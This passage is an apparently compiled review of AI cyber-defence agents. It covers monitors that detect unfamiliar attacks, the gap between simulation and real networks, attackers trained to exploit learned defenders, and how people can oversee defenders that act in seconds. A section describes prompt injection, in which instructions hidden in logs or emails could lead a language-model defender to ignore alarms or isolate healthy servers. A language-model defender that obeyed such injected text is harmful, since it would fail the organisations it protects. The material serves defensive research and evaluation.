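A defender that cannot handle every new attack might still detect when its observations fall outside the range of its training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) added a monitor that does this to a defender for Challenge 2 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*.

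They first recorded 10,000 episodes against each script, or a million steps per script. Each record contains the defender's observation $s$, its action $a$ and the next observation $s'$. During the game, the monitor looks up how probable the latest step was in these records and flags it if:

$$\Pr\big((s,a) \to s'\big) \le \rho$$

The threshold $\rho$ sets how rare a step must be for the monitor to flag it. With $\rho = 0$, the monitor flags only steps that never occurred in the records. The table shows the number of false alarms in 1,000 episodes against an attacker the defender already knew, where an episode counts as a false alarm if it contained at least one flagged step.

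| Threshold $\rho$ | Meander | B-line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only a threshold of zero is usable. Even a tiny threshold above zero flags nearly every episode, because a whole episode usually includes some rare steps. At zero, if each flagged episode contains only one false alarm, there are about 15 false alarms per 100,000 steps against Meander. If each step lasted one minute, that would be about one false alarm every five days.

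The researchers then had the attacker start as Meander and switch to B-line partway through. The monitor flagged the switch on the next step. The defender restored the affected machine and switched to its B-line policy one step later. Each episode had at most two flagged steps when the defender restored the machine. Without the restoration, the game continued into unfamiliar states even after the defender had switched policy.

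The researchers repeated the test after removing everything the defender had learned about B-line. The monitor still detected the change promptly, but it then flagged many more steps because the defender had no suitable policy. The study does not report a rate of missed changes. Also, B-line was unknown only to this defender and used no new techniques.

Restoring a machine is a reasonable emergency response, but it does not repair the flaw that let the intruder in. Samaddar and colleagues intend the defender to hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, although no experts took part in the experiment.

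A record of what the attacker did would help those experts. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) trained a program to infer the attacker's last action from the defender's observations. It correctly identified the action and its target machine 95% of the time for B-line, 78% for Meander, and 84% for an attacker that changed from Meander to B-line. If no learned model fits the attacker, the system saves the observations for later analysis. The training needed the true list of the attacker's actions, which is available in a simulator but not during a real intrusion.

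The monitor also depends on the simulator because it looks for exact matches among 52-bit observations, and only a small fraction of the possible combinations ever occur in Challenge 2. On a working network, where software and users change constantly, exact matches would be rare and the monitor could flag almost everything. A practical version would have to have a way to determine which differences matter.

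It would also miss an attack that looks like ordinary activity. If a stealthy exploit raises no alarm, the defender sees the same thing as if nothing had happened, so there is nothing unfamiliar to flag. The first anomaly detector on the Raspberry Pi had the same problem with real malware. For three of the six programs, it could barely tell an infected device from a healthy one.

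## Does a defender trained in simulation work on a real network?

A defender trained in simulation can send working commands to real machines, but it is not yet reliable enough to leave in charge of them. In the largest test so far, on 37 virtual machines, the best trained defender did better than a simple rule but far worse than people. Against one of the two attackers, it did worse than no defence at all. Nobody appears to have published a test on an organisation's live network.

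The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the training environment and the real network. Researchers usually measure it on an emulated network, where virtual machines run real operating systems and software.

### Where the gap comes from

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and a real network into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from turning continuous, overlapping events into the steps, observations, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning needs. Training on a real network with real users and attackers would close the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap.

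User behaviour is one source of the virtualisation gap. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained defenders that could stop an intruder by switching machines off. On the test network, scripted office workers switched the machines back on. The researchers took this ability away, but real employees would still have it. Faults in a simulator cause similar trouble. A defender trained in the original CAGE Challenge 2 could come to rely on the remove action's false reports of success.

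Turn-taking is an example of the modelling gap. If the simulation always gives the defender a move between the attacker's break-in and next step, the defender can learn to wait for the break-in and then remove the intruder. On a real network, the attacker may gain root access while the defender's command is still in a queue.

The length of a step also affects how far ahead a defender plans, so the same discount factor can produce a longer planning horizon on one network than on another. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Those 69 steps take less than six minutes if each step lasts five seconds, but more than half an hour if each lasts 30 seconds.

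Hicks and colleagues also warn about "magic" observations, which a simulator can supply but real sensors cannot, such as a flag that shows whether a machine is compromised. Real alerts must be translated before a trained defender can use them, so Nyberg and colleagues wrote rules that matched alerts to attack steps. Because of a mistake, one sign of intrusion, an attempt to connect to another part of the network, never reached the defenders during the evaluation.

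### One restore, from the simulator to a real machine

In CAGE Challenge 2, restoring a machine is a single action. On a real machine, an operator would typically have to do the following:

1. Obtain administrator credentials for the machine or for the platform that runs it. An intruder with root access may have read any password stored on the machine itself.
2. Cut the machine off from the network but keep a route open for management. The first blocking command that Nyberg and colleagues wrote also stopped the machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened on it.
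3. Copy any evidence and recent files that are worth keeping. If the last backup ran at midnight and the restore begins at 3 p.m., the users could otherwise lose 15 hours of work.
4. Wipe the disk and load a clean image, which may be out of date. When an accident erased the researchers' whole test network, the saved copies lacked some later additions, and they had to put these back by hand.
5. Repair the flaw that let the intruder in and change any stolen passwords. Otherwise the intruder can return by the same route.
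6. Reconnect the machine and check that its services work. Nyberg and colleagues allowed half an hour for their network to settle after each reset.

Any of these steps can fail. If the disk is wiped but the image does not load, the intruder is removed but the machine is unusable, a state that Challenge 2 does not include. Nyberg and colleagues assumed that every defensive command would succeed, but some never ran, for example because a message queue was full. Checking whether a command had worked was difficult because a machine that has been switched off cannot send confirmation.

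In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) made the simulated actions in Challenge 2 more detailed by adding separate actions for patching, isolating and reconnecting a machine.

The two most detailed tests on emulated networks still lack a full restore. Nyberg and colleagues' defenders could only switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. In *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026), the defender could isolate or reboot a machine. A control program carried out "isolate" by changing the cloud platform's access rules, and "reboot" by sending a command over a remote login. A reboot clears malicious code from memory but does not replace infected files on the disk.

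### The first transfers

In 2021, CybORG's designers tested agents trained in their simulator on a matching emulated network. Du and Kiekintveld report that 66% of the transfers succeeded. Kunz and colleagues point out that the rest failed even though the network had only three machines, arranged in a line. Nyberg and Johnson report in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) that the public version of CybORG contains only the simulator, so other researchers cannot simply repeat the test.

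In 2024, Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme reported a trial on a physical test network of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. A trained defender faced a staged attack in which the intruder set up a hidden control channel, scanned the network and guessed passwords. At each stage the defender blocked particular connections and left the machines running. The programme judged all three responses suitable and comparable to a human defender's. It did not report the number of trials or a success rate, so the result shows that a learned defender can act on real equipment, but not how often it acts correctly.

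The programme's work on vehicles took place in a simulator. *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (Cheah, Stone and colleagues, 2024) models a convoy of military trucks that follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. The attacker sends false GPS messages inside the lead vehicle to divert the convoy. The navigation system rejects any position too far from its current estimate, so once the false messages have shifted that estimate, it rejects the true position too. One agent therefore has to block the false messages before another resets the navigation system. The trained agents managed this, but the attack was scripted.

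A third project built CAESAR, a paired simulator and emulator. The defender's actions correspond to commands in a commercial security product, and the attacker's to commands in Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool. Miles reported a first successful transfer from the simulator to the emulator and said this approach was more than 1,000 times faster than training on a real system, but did not say how well the transferred agents performed.

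The programme separately tried to move a defender from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, which includes physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 account that describes some success after a great deal of engineering work.

### The test on 37 machines

Nyberg and colleagues provide the most informative figures. Their emulated network had Windows and Linux machines in four sections, including office computers, a mail server and a payroll server. They trained defenders for two million steps in a simulator with varied attackers, entry points and layouts, then ran 134 two-hour episodes on the emulated network, with an automated tool carrying out the attacks. One version of the attacker followed the fastest route to the payroll server, and the other explored more widely.

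The defenders checked for new alerts every 30 seconds. At every step, they lost points for each machine the attacker controlled and each machine they had switched off or blocked. For an office computer, they lost 7 points per step while it was compromised, 5 while it was off and 2.5 while it was blocked. They had no command to undo either action, so if they switched off a healthy office computer at the start, they could lose about 1,200 points over a 240-step episode.

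The table shows the average number of points lost when scripted office workers were also using the network. The fixed rule responded to every sign of attack. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same task with the same two commands.

| Defender | Attacker that explores | Attacker on the fastest route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained without false alarms | 14,270 | 13,205 |
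| Trained with false and missed alarms | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the trained defenders were better overall than the fixed rule. Their figures support this only for the defender trained with false and missed alarms. The other trained defender lost more points than the rule against both attackers, with or without office workers.

Even the better defender's advantage over no defence is uncertain. Against the exploring attacker, this defender lost about 2,300 fewer points than no defence, but its results had a standard deviation of 4,745. Each defender played about 30 episodes across four combinations of attacker and users, or seven or eight per combination. The standard error of its average score is therefore about 1,700 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

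Against the attacker on the fastest route, the same defender lost twice as many points as no defence. It reduced the attack's damage from 2,883 points to 1,655, but its own actions lost another 4,157. If the other penalties stayed the same, the attack would have to do about 3.4 times as much damage before this defender was worth using. For the human defenders, the figure is only about 1.1, because their actions lost 815 points. Only five people took part, three against one attacker and two against the other, so their averages are rough. But they disrupted the network about a fifth as much as the best trained defender, mainly because they were better at recognising false alarms.

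Nyberg and colleagues say their approach is still far from practical, largely because it is sensitive to false alarms. The best possible score also depends on how much the organisation values keeping machines available, which was a high priority in this test.

### Transfer between simulators

A defender that works in only one simulator is unlikely to work on a real network, so testing it in another simulator is an easier first step. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tried this with attacking agents, training them in Cyberwheel and moving them, without retraining, to other environments that describe machines and actions differently.

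They used two kinds of translation. The first used hand-written rules to convert each environment's observations and actions into common stages of an attack, such as discovery and exploitation. The second added a neural network that learned to make observations from the two environments look alike. The table shows how often the agents won in Cyberwheel and in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator.

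| Translation | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Rules | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Rules and neural network | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The agents' wins fell less after the move with the neural network, but only because they had won much less often before it. Both kinds of translation led to about the same result in NetSecGame. The neural network made more difference in CyberBattleSim, which differs from Cyberwheel more than NetSecGame does, and where the agents won all 20 episodes with the network and none with the rules alone.

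The evidence about real systems is much weaker. Saika and colleagues compared the mix of actions chosen by the transferred agents with the mix chosen by an agent on an emulated network. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical mixes. It was 0.085 and 0.087 for the transferred agents and only slightly higher, at 0.111, for an agent without translation that never won. A similar mix of actions is therefore a poor sign of success, and it does not show whether the agent chose the right machines or acted in the right order. The researchers left full tests on emulated networks for later work.

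### How lifelike were the networks?

Nyberg and colleagues' network is the largest in these transfer tests, and they found no earlier comparable test with ten or more machines. Du and Kiekintveld used eight. The British programme said in 2024 that its trained defenders had protected at most about twenty machines, mainly in simulators. Many organisations have hundreds or thousands of machines.

The emulated networks ran real software, and the defender's commands had real effects. When Du and Kiekintveld's defender isolated a machine, the machine's users lost their connections. But the users followed scripts, and the attackers were automated tools or scripts with a limited set of techniques. The networks also returned to a saved state between episodes, so damage did not carry over.

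Some commercial security products now take defensive actions of their own, a complication mostly absent from these tests. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested defenders based on language models that adjusted the settings of Microsoft Defender XDR. They found that researchers had to trace each action to a particular setting to tell whether the agent or the product was responsible. The product's behaviour also changed during the evaluation, so defenders tested at different times might not have faced the same conditions.

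### Ways to narrow the gap

The best direct evidence is for varying the training conditions, although designers can only vary the conditions they think of. Nyberg and colleagues trained one defender with a 1% chance of a false or missed alarm for each type of attack step. False alarms were more common on the emulated network, at 3.3% when office workers were present, but the training still cut the points lost by 40% against the exploring attacker and by 56% against the other. Training with several network layouts may also have helped, since removing up to three machines from the emulated network made no significant difference to any defender's score.

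Another approach is to train on the emulated network itself. Du and Kiekintveld did this for three days, running eight copies of their network in parallel. Each episode took about eight minutes, so they could run at most about 4,100. To learn from so few, their program used the recorded results to build a model that predicts how the network will respond, and the defender did most of its practice inside that model. The defender lost 48 points per episode against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bolder one. A rule-based defender lost 138 and 88 against the same attackers, and two standard learning methods with the same training time lost between 76 and 118.

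This approach avoids errors from a hand-built simulator, but the predictive model can introduce its own errors. Du and Kiekintveld did not test a defender trained in an ordinary simulator, so their results do not show how much emulation helped. They also trained and tested on the same network with the same two scripted attackers. During training, the program received a record of the attacker's actual actions, which an organisation under attack would not have.

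Recorded data can also improve a defender trained in a simulator. CSLE, another training environment, measures how an emulated network behaves and uses those statistics in its simulator. Nyberg and colleagues suggest training in simulation first, then adjusting the policy with data from the real network, but they have not tested this. That data would need to include many different responses.

Before a defender controls anything, it could run on the real network and only recommend actions. This would show how it handles real alerts without interrupting anyone's work. The defender trained with false alarms chose to wait 94% of the time, so in a two-hour period with 240 checks it would make at most about 14 recommendations, few enough for an analyst to review. This trial would not show what happens when commands fail or users switch a machine back on, so the next stage would have to let the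 defender act on a few machines that the organisation can do without. The reports of the transfer tests include no results from a recommendation-only stage.

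## Can an attacker exploit the way a defender has learned?

In simulation, an attacker can exploit the way a defender has learned. In CAGE Challenge 4, the defenders KEEP and H-MARL Expert lose six to ten times as many points to attackers designed to hurt them as to the standard attacker.

An attacker can exploit a trained policy because it usually stays fixed after training. The same alarms produce the same probabilities of each action at every site that installs it, so an attacker with a copy can practise against it until an attack works. Training also rewards good average results, which can hide situations where the policy fails badly. *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, cites a case in which researchers trained an opponent that never learned to play Go well but consistently tricked a leading Go program into losing.

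### Three routes

An attacker can influence what the defender observes by choosing which genuine alarms to set off. Changing the observations directly is a different kind of attack. In image classification, a change too small for people to notice can alter the result, but a network intruder would need control of the logs and sensors to make such changes, which Meijer considers unrealistic.

An attacker can also choose behaviour that the defender's policy handles badly, such as ordinary steps in an unusual order. This overlaps with shaping the defender's observations, because most of the attacker's moves change what the defender sees.

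An attacker can also corrupt the defender's training, which is called poisoning. Tampering with the simulator, the rewards or the recorded data could teach the defender a wrong response. The experiments below attacked only defenders that had finished training, so they don't measure this danger. It is probably greatest for defenders that keep learning on live machines. In Feng and colleagues' Raspberry Pi system, for example, a server averages the neural networks from many devices, so a compromised device could in principle contribute a corrupted network.

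### An attacker that learned to distract

Meijer trained a defender on CAGE Challenge 2 against both scripted attackers, froze its policy, and then trained an attacker against it. The attacker had no access to the defender's neural network and could use only the game's normal actions. It trained for two million steps, the equivalent of 20,000 episodes. The table shows the results of 1,000 test episodes.

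| Attacker | Episodes with root access to the operational server | Episodes with the server disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Meander | 0% | 0% |
| B-line | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained against this defender | 99.7% | 40.6% |

The trained attacker gained time by diverting the defender. It renewed its activity on an office computer it had taken earlier, and when the defender responded there, the attacker used the extra step to advance elsewhere. The defender often prevented disruption only by restoring the server in the same step that the attacker tried to disrupt it. When episodes lasted 150 steps instead of 100, the attacker disrupted the server in 50.6% of them.

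This result comes from one average defender, which would have placed about twelfth in the original challenge. But the winning entry also failed badly against a learned attacker in tests by Potteiger and colleagues. The amount of practice the attacker needs is a bigger limitation. A real intruder could hardly make 20,000 attempts on a live network without anyone noticing, so it would need to practise on a copy of the defender or a close imitation. Meijer did not test whether the attack also works on other defenders.

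### The impact-focused attacker

An attacker can cause heavy losses without any training. Rice and colleagues wrote an impact-focused attacker for CAGE Challenge 4 by hand, using the standard attacker's actions. It exploits and escalates more often than the standard attacker, and once it has root access it spends almost all its moves on damage. It also prefers to return to machines where it already has root access, whereas the standard attacker picks machines at random. Against this attacker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76.

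Comparing milder versions of the attacker shows which change matters most. Each percentage in the table is the share of the attacker's machine choices that it reserves for machines it already controls.

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187 |
| New action probabilities, random choice of machine | −317 |
| New probabilities, 4% reserved | −325 |
| New probabilities, 16% reserved | −539 |
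| New probabilities, 32% reserved | −773 |
| New probabilities, 48% reserved | −928 |
| New probabilities, 64% reserved (full version) | −1,116 |

Changing how often the attacker chooses each action lowers the score by 129 points. The attacker's preference for machines it already controls accounts for the other 799 points, or 86% of the fall.

A lower score can mean that the defence became weaker or that the game became harsher. Rice and colleagues do not separate the two, but their other runs allow a rough estimate. In runs where a script that followed the alarms assisted KEEP, the standard attacker was present on the defended machines 20.8% of the time and the impact-focused attacker 20.1%, but the scores were −263 and −1,081 respectively. KEEP therefore limited both attackers' access about equally well, but the impact-focused one did far more damage with the access it had. The percentages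 count limited and root access alike, so a shift towards root access could go undetected.

Much of this damage was avoidable. A simple rule that saw the true state of the network and restored any compromised machine scored −275 against the impact-focused attacker. Even if that rule lost nothing to the standard attacker, the harsher game would account for at most 275 of the 928 extra points that KEEP lost, or 30%. For H-MARL Expert, the limit is 39%. The rest of the extra loss comes mainly from intrusions that the defenders missed or left in place, which had lost them few points against the standard attacker. Real defenders would still suffer some of these losses, because they never have perfect information.

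Unfamiliar attacker behaviour does not by itself make KEEP perform worse. Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against eight other scripted attackers, most of which concentrate on particular targets, and it scored better against seven of them than against the standard attacker.

### Attack programs written by a language model

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such weaknesses. One language model condenses the logs of earlier attacks, a second plans a strategy, and a third turns the plan into a program that controls the attacker for a whole episode. The planner earns reward for milestones such as root access or disruption, and loses reward for failed moves. Only the planner learns, and at seven billion parameters it is small by current standards. The researchers trained a separate planner against each defender.

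The table shows the defenders' scores against the standard attacker, an attacker trained with ordinary PPO, and Trident. The first four rows are from CAGE Challenge 4.

| Defender | Standard | PPO attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Another H-MARL version | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Independent PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
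| Cyberwheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

Points lost in Challenge 4 rose by an average of 628% with Trident and 36% with the PPO attacker. In Cyberwheel, both Trident and the PPO attacker cut the defender's reward by 99%. That reward reflects how well the defender's decoys work, and Trident's attacker had learned to abandon suspicious machines after repeated failures.

These figures do not show how much protection remained. In Challenge 4 the planner prioritised machines where it already had root access, much like the impact-focused attacker, so part of the loss again came from the game being harsher. Masukawa and colleagues report no defender with perfect information for comparison. Training the attacker also made little difference against H-MARL Expert, which scored −843 against the hand-written attacker and −850 against Trident.

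The other H-MARL version lost only a third as many points to the PPO attacker as to the standard scripted attacker, another case of a badly trained attacker making a defender look safer than it is.

### Making the defender cause the outage

A network defender can switch off the services it protects. An attacker that wants an outage may therefore only need to produce signs of an intrusion that convince the defender to shut those services down. This report calls this tactic induced shutdown.

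Meijer came across an unplanned example in early versions of the training, when the attacker kept retaking the same machine and the defender kept restoring it. Meijer compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a machine unavailable to its users. The attacker was earning reward for each new break-in, so Meijer changed its rewards to make it pursue the operational server instead.

No study here measures a deliberate attack of this kind that uses only false signs, but defenders already make many unnecessary interventions when nobody is trying to provoke them. Rice and colleagues found that more than half of KEEP's restores were on machines with no intruder. Remembering past alarms helps only modestly. In runs with the standard attacker, machines that had raised an alarm since their last clean-up held an intruder 28.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for all defended machines.

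An attacker can cause a lot of disruption with little effort. In Challenge 4, a fast scan has a 75% chance of raising an alarm, and restoring a machine takes five steps. A defender that restored a machine after every such alarm would therefore lose an average of 3.75 machine-steps of service for each step the attacker spent scanning. KEEP is more selective, but an attacker could look for the alarms it responds to.

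### Prompt injection

Defenders that use language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. The model receives both its instructions and this material as text, and can confuse the two. A defending model might read log entries, file names and emails, all of which an intruder can influence. A successful injection could make it ignore an alarm or isolate a healthy server.

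The tests of language models in Challenge 4 provide little evidence about this risk, because the standard attacker cannot write messages for the defender to read.

Lanier and colleagues include prompt injection in a game where the machines on the network are language-model agents. An injected agent pursues the attacker's goal, often while finishing its legitimate task, so nothing appears to have failed. It can also pass the hidden instructions to other agents. The attacker chooses between a stealthy method, which leaves the agent's normal work intact, and a more damaging one that is easier to detect.

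The defender in this game has four actions:

- **Audit** an agent, which gives an unreliable signal of whether it is compromised.
- **Reprompt** it, the gentlest correction.
- **Reset** it, which restores normal behaviour but erases the agent's working context.
- **Isolate** it, which stops the spread but cuts off its communication.

The attacker cannot see resets, so it has to probe to find out which agents it still controls. The defender is not exposed to injection. The published results cover the resources needed to find good strategies, but not how often injection succeeds or how much harm it does.

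### Counter-measures and their costs

The most direct response is to train the defender against attackers that adapt to it. Results so far are mixed. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP further against the impact-focused attacker in three runs, and it gained an average of about 26, 72 and 109 points, a small part of the 928 it had lost. Against a milder version of that attacker, extra training improved the score in one run and lowered it in two. Potteiger and colleagues had much more success retraining KEEP against new techniques, though it then did slightly worse against the old scripts.

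Adaptive training also needs a lot of computing power. Trident ran on three data-centre graphics processors, two of them used to train the planner. Meijer notes, citing earlier work on simulated robots, that an attacker can repeat its search against the retrained defender. Training towards an equilibrium is meant to address this but requires many more simulations.

Protecting the defender's inputs better is a less demanding precaution. Integrity checks on logs can reveal tampering, but they don't help against real events that an attacker causes on purpose. Removing the alarms that are easiest to trigger would help with those, but the defender would miss more intrusions. Even with all alarms in use, the remembered alarms covered only 52% of the time that intruders spent on KEEP's machines. Giving a language model only fixed fields, such as the machine and the type of alarm, would leave much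 less room for hidden instructions, but it would also remove much of the context that makes the model useful.

Limiting a defender's actions can contain a shutdown that an attacker provokes. In Challenge 4, each of the five agents can carry out only one action at a time, so at most five machines can be undergoing a restore. A stricter limit may weaken the defence during a real attack. With the all-seeing supervising script that Rice and colleagues wrote, KEEP scored −490 against the impact-focused attacker when the script had to wait 32 steps between orders to the same agent, and −328 when it had no waiting period but a cap of 77 orders per episode. Against the standard attacker, a similar waiting period did no apparent harm. If the limit is a fixed number of actions, an attacker could also use it up with false alarms before starting the real intrusion. Asking a person to approve disruptive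 actions avoids a fixed limit but adds delay.

The last option is to fall back on fixed rules when the learned policy seems to be failing. This might not reduce protection much. Rice and colleagues tested several defenders, each with the same supervising script, against the impact-focused attacker. A hand-written defender that restored a machine after its second alarm, or when it found a confirmed malicious file, scored −373, better than H-MARL Expert (−428) and KEEP (−491). However, they did not report how the hand-written defender performs without the script. In tests by Nyberg and colleagues on 37 emulated machines, a different fixed rule did worse than the best trained defender.

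Fixed rules are also easy to predict. An attacker that knew the second alarm triggers a restore could cause outages at will by setting off alarms. It might first behave strangely to make the defender switch to those rules.

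## How can people oversee a defender that acts in seconds?

If people had to approve every action of a defender that acts in seconds, it would lose most of its speed. They can instead decide in advance which actions it may take alone, review those soon afterwards, and require human approval for the most harmful actions. Official guidance from 2026 is broadly consistent with this approach. There is little evidence that it would work with a learned defender, because the main experiments tested people and agents separately.

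### Three forms of oversight

With approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. With supervision, it acts immediately while a person watches and can stop it. With bounded autonomy, it acts alone within limits set beforehand, and people check its records afterwards. The limits might specify which machines the agent may touch, how many it may isolate in an hour and how long a block may last.

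CSET points out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step, but some of its actions, such as stopping a service or wiping a computer, are risky. Even human defenders rarely have full authority to act. CSET suggests a scale of autonomy like the one for driverless cars, with the level depending on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do. Most of the people it consulted saw partial autonomy as a necessary step before full autonomy.

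A person supervising an agent that gives an order every few seconds cannot judge an order before it takes effect and can only prevent the next one. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has similarly warned that problems are harder to spot when actions happen faster than people can review them. Intervening can also make the defence worse. In CAGE Challenge 4, a script with full visibility lowered the scores of two defenders by sending orders to busy agents.

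Some parts of an intrusion can be slow, though. CSET notes that large file transfers take time and that automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection, so people can still make some decisions at their own pace.

### What approval costs in time

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions a day, and 10 of them concern real intrusions. It detects 90% of the intrusions and wrongly proposes an action in 0.1% of the other cases. The number of actions it proposes is:

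$$10 \times 0.9 + 99{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 109$$

Nine of these are right and 100 are wrong. Reviewing all 109 at five minutes each would take a person about nine hours, which is more than a working day. An intruder can move in minutes. In the break-in at the US supercomputing centre, the captured server was scanning outside machines two minutes after the attacker got in.

The nine hours are the total workload, and the delay for a single action is usually much shorter. Proposals that arrive evenly come every 13 minutes, so a reviewer on duty day and night could handle each in five minutes. But alarms tend to come in bursts. If ten proposals arrive together, the reviewer decides on the last one after 50 minutes. If nobody works at night, a proposal may wait until morning.

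A better detector reduces the reviewer's workload. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the agent would propose about 19 actions a day and the reviewer would need about 95 minutes to check them, but each action would still wait at least five minutes.

Without approval, the agent would carry out all 109 actions. If each takes a machine out of use for half an hour, the 100 mistakes cost users 50 machine-hours a day. Whether this is worse than waiting depends on two quantities. Let $H$ be the extra harm that the delay causes in a real intrusion and $C$ the harm of an unnecessary action. Acting at once is better on average if:

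$$9H > 100C, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad H > 11C$$

This assumes that the reviewer is always right and leaves out the reviewer's time. $C$ may be close to zero for a short block on one outside address, so the agent should act, but it may be very large for wiping a server that holds unsaved work.

Acting first and reviewing afterwards can reduce $C$. The agent isolates the machine at once, and a person decides within five minutes whether to reconnect it. Users then lose about eight machine-hours a day instead of 50 to the 100 mistakes. This works only if somebody is available to review the action. If nobody is, a time limit on the isolation would protect users but also let a real intruder back in.

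### Matching oversight to the action

An organisation therefore needs to sort defensive actions before an attack begins. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes an NCSC framework for judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It calls for human approval of actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. Under the guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

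The table is one way to apply these tests to the defensive actions in the training games and on real networks.

| Action | Effect on users | How people can undo it | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine a machine or place a decoy | Little or none | Remove the decoy | The agent acts alone |
| Block one outside address | Small, unless customers use it | Lift the block | The agent acts alone, with a time limit on the block |
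| Isolate an office computer | One person loses network access | Reconnect it | The agent acts at once and a person reviews it within minutes |
| Isolate a shared server | Many people lose a service | Reconnect it, though interrupted work may be lost | Approval, except in emergencies that the owner has defined in advance |
| Restore a machine | Users lose the machine and perhaps recent work | Only from a copy made beforehand | Approval |
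| Delete logs | None at first, but investigators lose evidence | Only from a copy made beforehand | Approval |

Restoring a machine is the hardest case because trained defenders do it so often. Under the joint guidance, a person would have to approve each restore. The agent could isolate the machine while waiting for approval, which would contain the intruder and keep the disk intact.

The right category also depends on which computer is affected and when. Isolating a computer that controls a drone is more serious during a mission than the day before. The limits also have to cover an agent's actions in total as well as individually, because cutting off one office computer inconveniences one person, but cutting off 500 closes the office.

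The joint guidance suggests having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and adding a human approver when the stakes are high. A second agent could check a proposal in seconds, but it would add little protection if it received the same alarms and was trained in the same simulator, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

### The case for more autonomy

Dudman and Bull say British defence-funded research aims for fully autonomous cyber defence, to reduce the need for people and respond faster. In July 2026 the NCSC announced a national plan called Cyber Shield. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, pairs of red and blue agents would work across critical infrastructure, with the red probing for weaknesses and the blue defending in real time. The organisations that own the systems would control the agents.

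The main argument for the plan is speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports the NCSC's view that AI lets attackers do in minutes what once took weeks, such as finding flaws and surveying targets. The agency also expects attackers to automate whole intrusions soon. Haigh (2026) wrote in December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

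Staff shortages are the other argument. CSET cites a 2022 American report of 700,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs and a 2021 British report of a basic skills gap in half of all businesses. These figures are several years old, and because they cover general skills, they do not measure how many organisations lack someone to approve a defensive action at night.

The evidence on attack speed is mixed. Martin wrote in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. During security evaluations that summer, AI models from four companies reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

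Cyber Shield is still largely a plan. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists what the NCSC says it needs:

- agents that are reliable and can explain themselves
- secure ways for agents in different organisations to cooperate
- automatic discovery and mitigation of flaws
- sharing of information about attacks between organisations
- scanning of critical British internet addresses
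- rapid national measures, such as blocking known malicious domains

The scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The July announcement gave no timetable, though in May the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, spoke of an operational system within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

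Security specialists welcomed the idea but doubted that organisations could use it. One told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed, and expected public bodies to struggle with the cost. Another asked whether anybody would act on the flaws the scans found. A third said that many weaknesses are poor passwords and wrong settings, which an AI agent might not flag. A specialist quoted by SecurityBrief UK asked how autonomous repair would work on networks that cannot run a basic patch cycle.

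These are opinions, mostly about adoption, and several come from companies that sell security products or services. Even an organisation with modern systems would need to know how often the blue agents take down healthy systems, and the plan does not yet give that rate. Mistakes matter more in a national system, because one wrongly blocked domain could affect users across the country.

### The case for caution

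Two months later, the NCSC itself published the best-known argument for caution, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture. Martin describes the argument as having three steps.

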